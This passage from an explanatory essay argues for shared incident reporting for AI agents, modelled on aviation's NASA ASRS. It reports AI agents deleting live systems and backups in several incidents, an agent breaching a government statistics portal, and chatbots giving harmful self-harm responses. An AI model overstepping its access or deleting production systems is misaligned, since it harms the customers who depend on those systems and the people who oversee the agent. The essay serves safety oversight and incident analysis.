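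A company that hasn't done an audit knows even less. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes how to calculate bounds that widen as more incidents go unreported. If up to a quarter of the 182 incidents attributed to humans might have involved AI, the ratio could range from 0.30 to about 1.4.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. For the billing company:

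2,500 changes × 2.4% × 30% recorded = 18 recorded incidents

Suppose the company adds a required question about AI to its form, and the recorded share doubles from 30% to 60%. Even if the actual number of incidents fell from 60 to 45, the recorded number would rise from 18 to 27, and the AI would seem to be getting worse.

Ignoring usage can also make AI look worse than it is. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of US chatbot conversations with harmful responses about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on these subjects tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough extrapolations, mostly from OpenAI's figures about its own users.

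### Who acts on the wrong numbers

The arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but its consequences are mostly inferred. Researchers have documented parts of the chain, though no study seems to trace how unrecorded AI incidents affect later decisions.

Inside the company, managers would probably aim fixes at people. If they divided the safety budget in proportion to recorded incidents, AI tools would get 9% of it instead of 30%. More money might go to staff training, which Dekker and Laursen found can fail to stop repeat incidents.

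The agent's developer may never learn of the failure, in which case it can't train its next model to avoid it. A deletion the customer wanted can look the same in the developer's logs as an unwanted one. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Only Microsoft's and Nvidia's mentioned downstream attribution, meaning ways to trace what a model does after it reaches customers, though the other developers may do this without saying so.

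Other companies can then repeat the mistake. In the Kiro, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, which happened within five months of each other, agents had delete access they didn't need and used it to delete live systems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells AI security products, and the total doesn't show how many cases had the same cause. Similar failures clearly recur, but whether shared reports would have prevented any of these is a guess, because a company can hear about another company's deletion and still leave its own access rights unchanged.

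Insurers do not yet have a systematic history of claims for AI agents, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which instead estimates losses from scenarios. An insurer that set its premium from the billing company's postmortems would expect 18 AI incidents a year instead of 60, and the premium would cover only 30% of the expected losses. Public data might not correct this underestimate. Trout and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI attracts attention and may miss more incidents as AI becomes routine.

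Regulators can't rely on financial filings either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research showing that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, even after they happen. Regulators plausibly set worse priorities as a result, but these sources don't show that.

### How aviation shares near misses

Aviation has a clearer example of a repeated failure. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots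 at other airlines, so the TWA crew never received a warning that might have helped them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who filed them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* says that people in aviation were still uneasy about reporting to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

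Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can send in reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each one within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

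- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA can't fix anything itself, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

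ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% enter the database. The number of reports also depends on who is encouraged to file them. Flight Safety Foundation reports that air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to 10% after a new reporting programme for them began. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study in which voluntary reports tended to rise after accidents, and interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame as a reason for not reporting.

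The encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* therefore advises caution about any statistics based on how often something appears in the reports. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. A similar system for AI could warn other companies about shared backups and excessive access, but it couldn't correct the billing company's 0.30.

### What AI has instead

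The two best-known public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. Its human editors had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, so its coverage depends heavily on what those people happen to read. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, its term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It uses language models to sort news articles and can split one incident into several if the articles about it appear more than four days apart.

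The OECD's larger total doesn't necessarily mean better coverage. Mengesha and colleagues found 85 entries in its monitor that matched their question about US chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, four individual cases remained.

The overlap between the two databases can't give a reliable estimate of how many incidents are missing, because both draw on much of the same news. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* gives no such estimate for aviation, for a similar reason.

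News reports also rarely include the evidence reviewers need. One of the database's reports on the Kiro outage is a blog post, the AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). It states that Kiro acted without asking permission, although the public evidence doesn't settle this, and it includes no log, prompt display or model version. Someone studying approval prompts could easily misclassify the incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, such databases usually lack sensitive material, such as reasoning traces, because reporting to them is voluntary.

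AI companies share some information confidentially. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and credits the scheme with concrete safety improvements. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) but doesn't give the number of reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's use as unclear.

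| System | Who receives reports | Protection for the reporter | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Anonymity, and no fine or suspension under set conditions | Can't show how common a problem is |
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | Anonymous submission, but no immunity | Mostly news, without logs |
| OECD monitor | Language models that sort news articles | None, since it collects published stories | Duplicates and general stories |
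| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | Confidentiality among members | Customers can't take part, and ordinary outages fall outside its scope |

The US government may create a broader reporting system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a way for AI labs to report incidents to federal officials. In November, the task force discussed encouraging critical-infrastructure providers to report problems without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no requirement, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

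Companies mostly choose when to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, but cautions that individual reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

AI therefore lacks several conditions that make ASRS work. The billing engineer has no widely used, neutral body to report to, and no organisation is responsible for passing the lesson to every company with a similar agent. Legal protection would also be harder to arrange. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it would be the one imposing the penalty, but an engineer has more to fear from an employer or a customer's lawyers. An AI regulator couldn't protect the engineer from them without a new law.

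Aviation also counts flights, and it investigates accidents separately from ASRS. AI has few comparable counts of use. One advantage AI has over aviation is that other companies can replay an agent's decision if they know the model and the situation.

### A minimum shared record

Companies could start by agreeing on a short record for incidents involving an agent. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that already requires the model's name and version, and lets reporters mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown. But it has no specific questions about what the approver saw, how long they took, or how many similar actions the agent performed without trouble. A shorter record with those additions could look like this for the billing example.

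| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of control | The AI proposes and a person approves each action | Known |
| Model version | The vendor's dated version name, copied from the saved settings | Known |
| What the agent proposed | Recreating the live billing environment to clear one stuck job | Known |
| What the approver saw | A one-line summary that didn't list what the command would delete | Estimated, by displaying the request again |
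| Time to approve | 6 seconds, on the 41st approval of the day | Known |
| Permissions held | The engineer's role, including the right to delete live systems | Known |
| Number of such actions in all | One of that day's 41 requests; no total for the year yet | Unknown until someone searches the logs |
| Outcome | Environment and backups deleted; billing down for five hours | Known |

An engineer at another company could read this record in a minute and check whether their own agent uses people's roles. The record deliberately has no field for root cause. Amazon and its critics disagree about what caused the Kiro outage, but Amazon could fill in every row without conceding that AI was to blame.

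The number of actions is the hardest field to fill in and the easiest to misuse. One deletion in 41 requests is not the agent's normal rate, because reviewers chose to examine that day only after something went wrong. Companies should report totals every quarter, including quarters without incidents. Otherwise, a company with one deletion in 1,000 requests would look the same as a company with one in 100,000, and companies with no deletions would not appear at all.

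### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Filling in the record would be cheap. General Aviation News (2025) gives an official estimate that ASRS reporting takes 50,000 hours a year, based on 100,000 reports at half an hour each. The article says employees spend this time, but "burden hours" in a US government notice normally measure the time people spend filling in a form. At half an hour per report, the billing company would spend 30 hours a year on its 60 AI incidents. At $100 an hour, that is $3,000, or 1% of what the five-hour outage cost.

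Experts have to read the records, so whoever receives them would have higher costs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions can bury useful reports, which is a reasonable objection to collecting records of every strange thing an agent does. A scheme could start with actions that delete or change live systems, including near misses, and expand if its staff can keep up.

Privacy is harder to protect. The record contains no names or customer data, but the billing company's customers would probably recognise a five-hour outage. The receiving body could publish "several hours" and leave out the date and the industry. It should keep the model version, because other companies need it to run a replay. The FAA notes that its copy of the ASRS database once omitted aircraft make and model, which must have made it harder to find faults in a particular aircraft. Destroying the original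 report, as NASA does, would protect the engineer but prevent investigators from returning to it. The company could keep the full logs itself and share only the short record.

Vendors may object that a popular model will attract the most reports even if it is the safest, which is a good reason to publish the number of actions alongside the number of incidents. The record doesn't require the vendor's training methods or system prompt, so it reveals few technical secrets, but usage totals could be commercially sensitive. Companies could give exact totals to the neutral body, which would publish only combined rates. Publishing each company's total as a broad range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 actions, would also protect the exact figure, but would leave the incident rate uncertain by a factor of ten.
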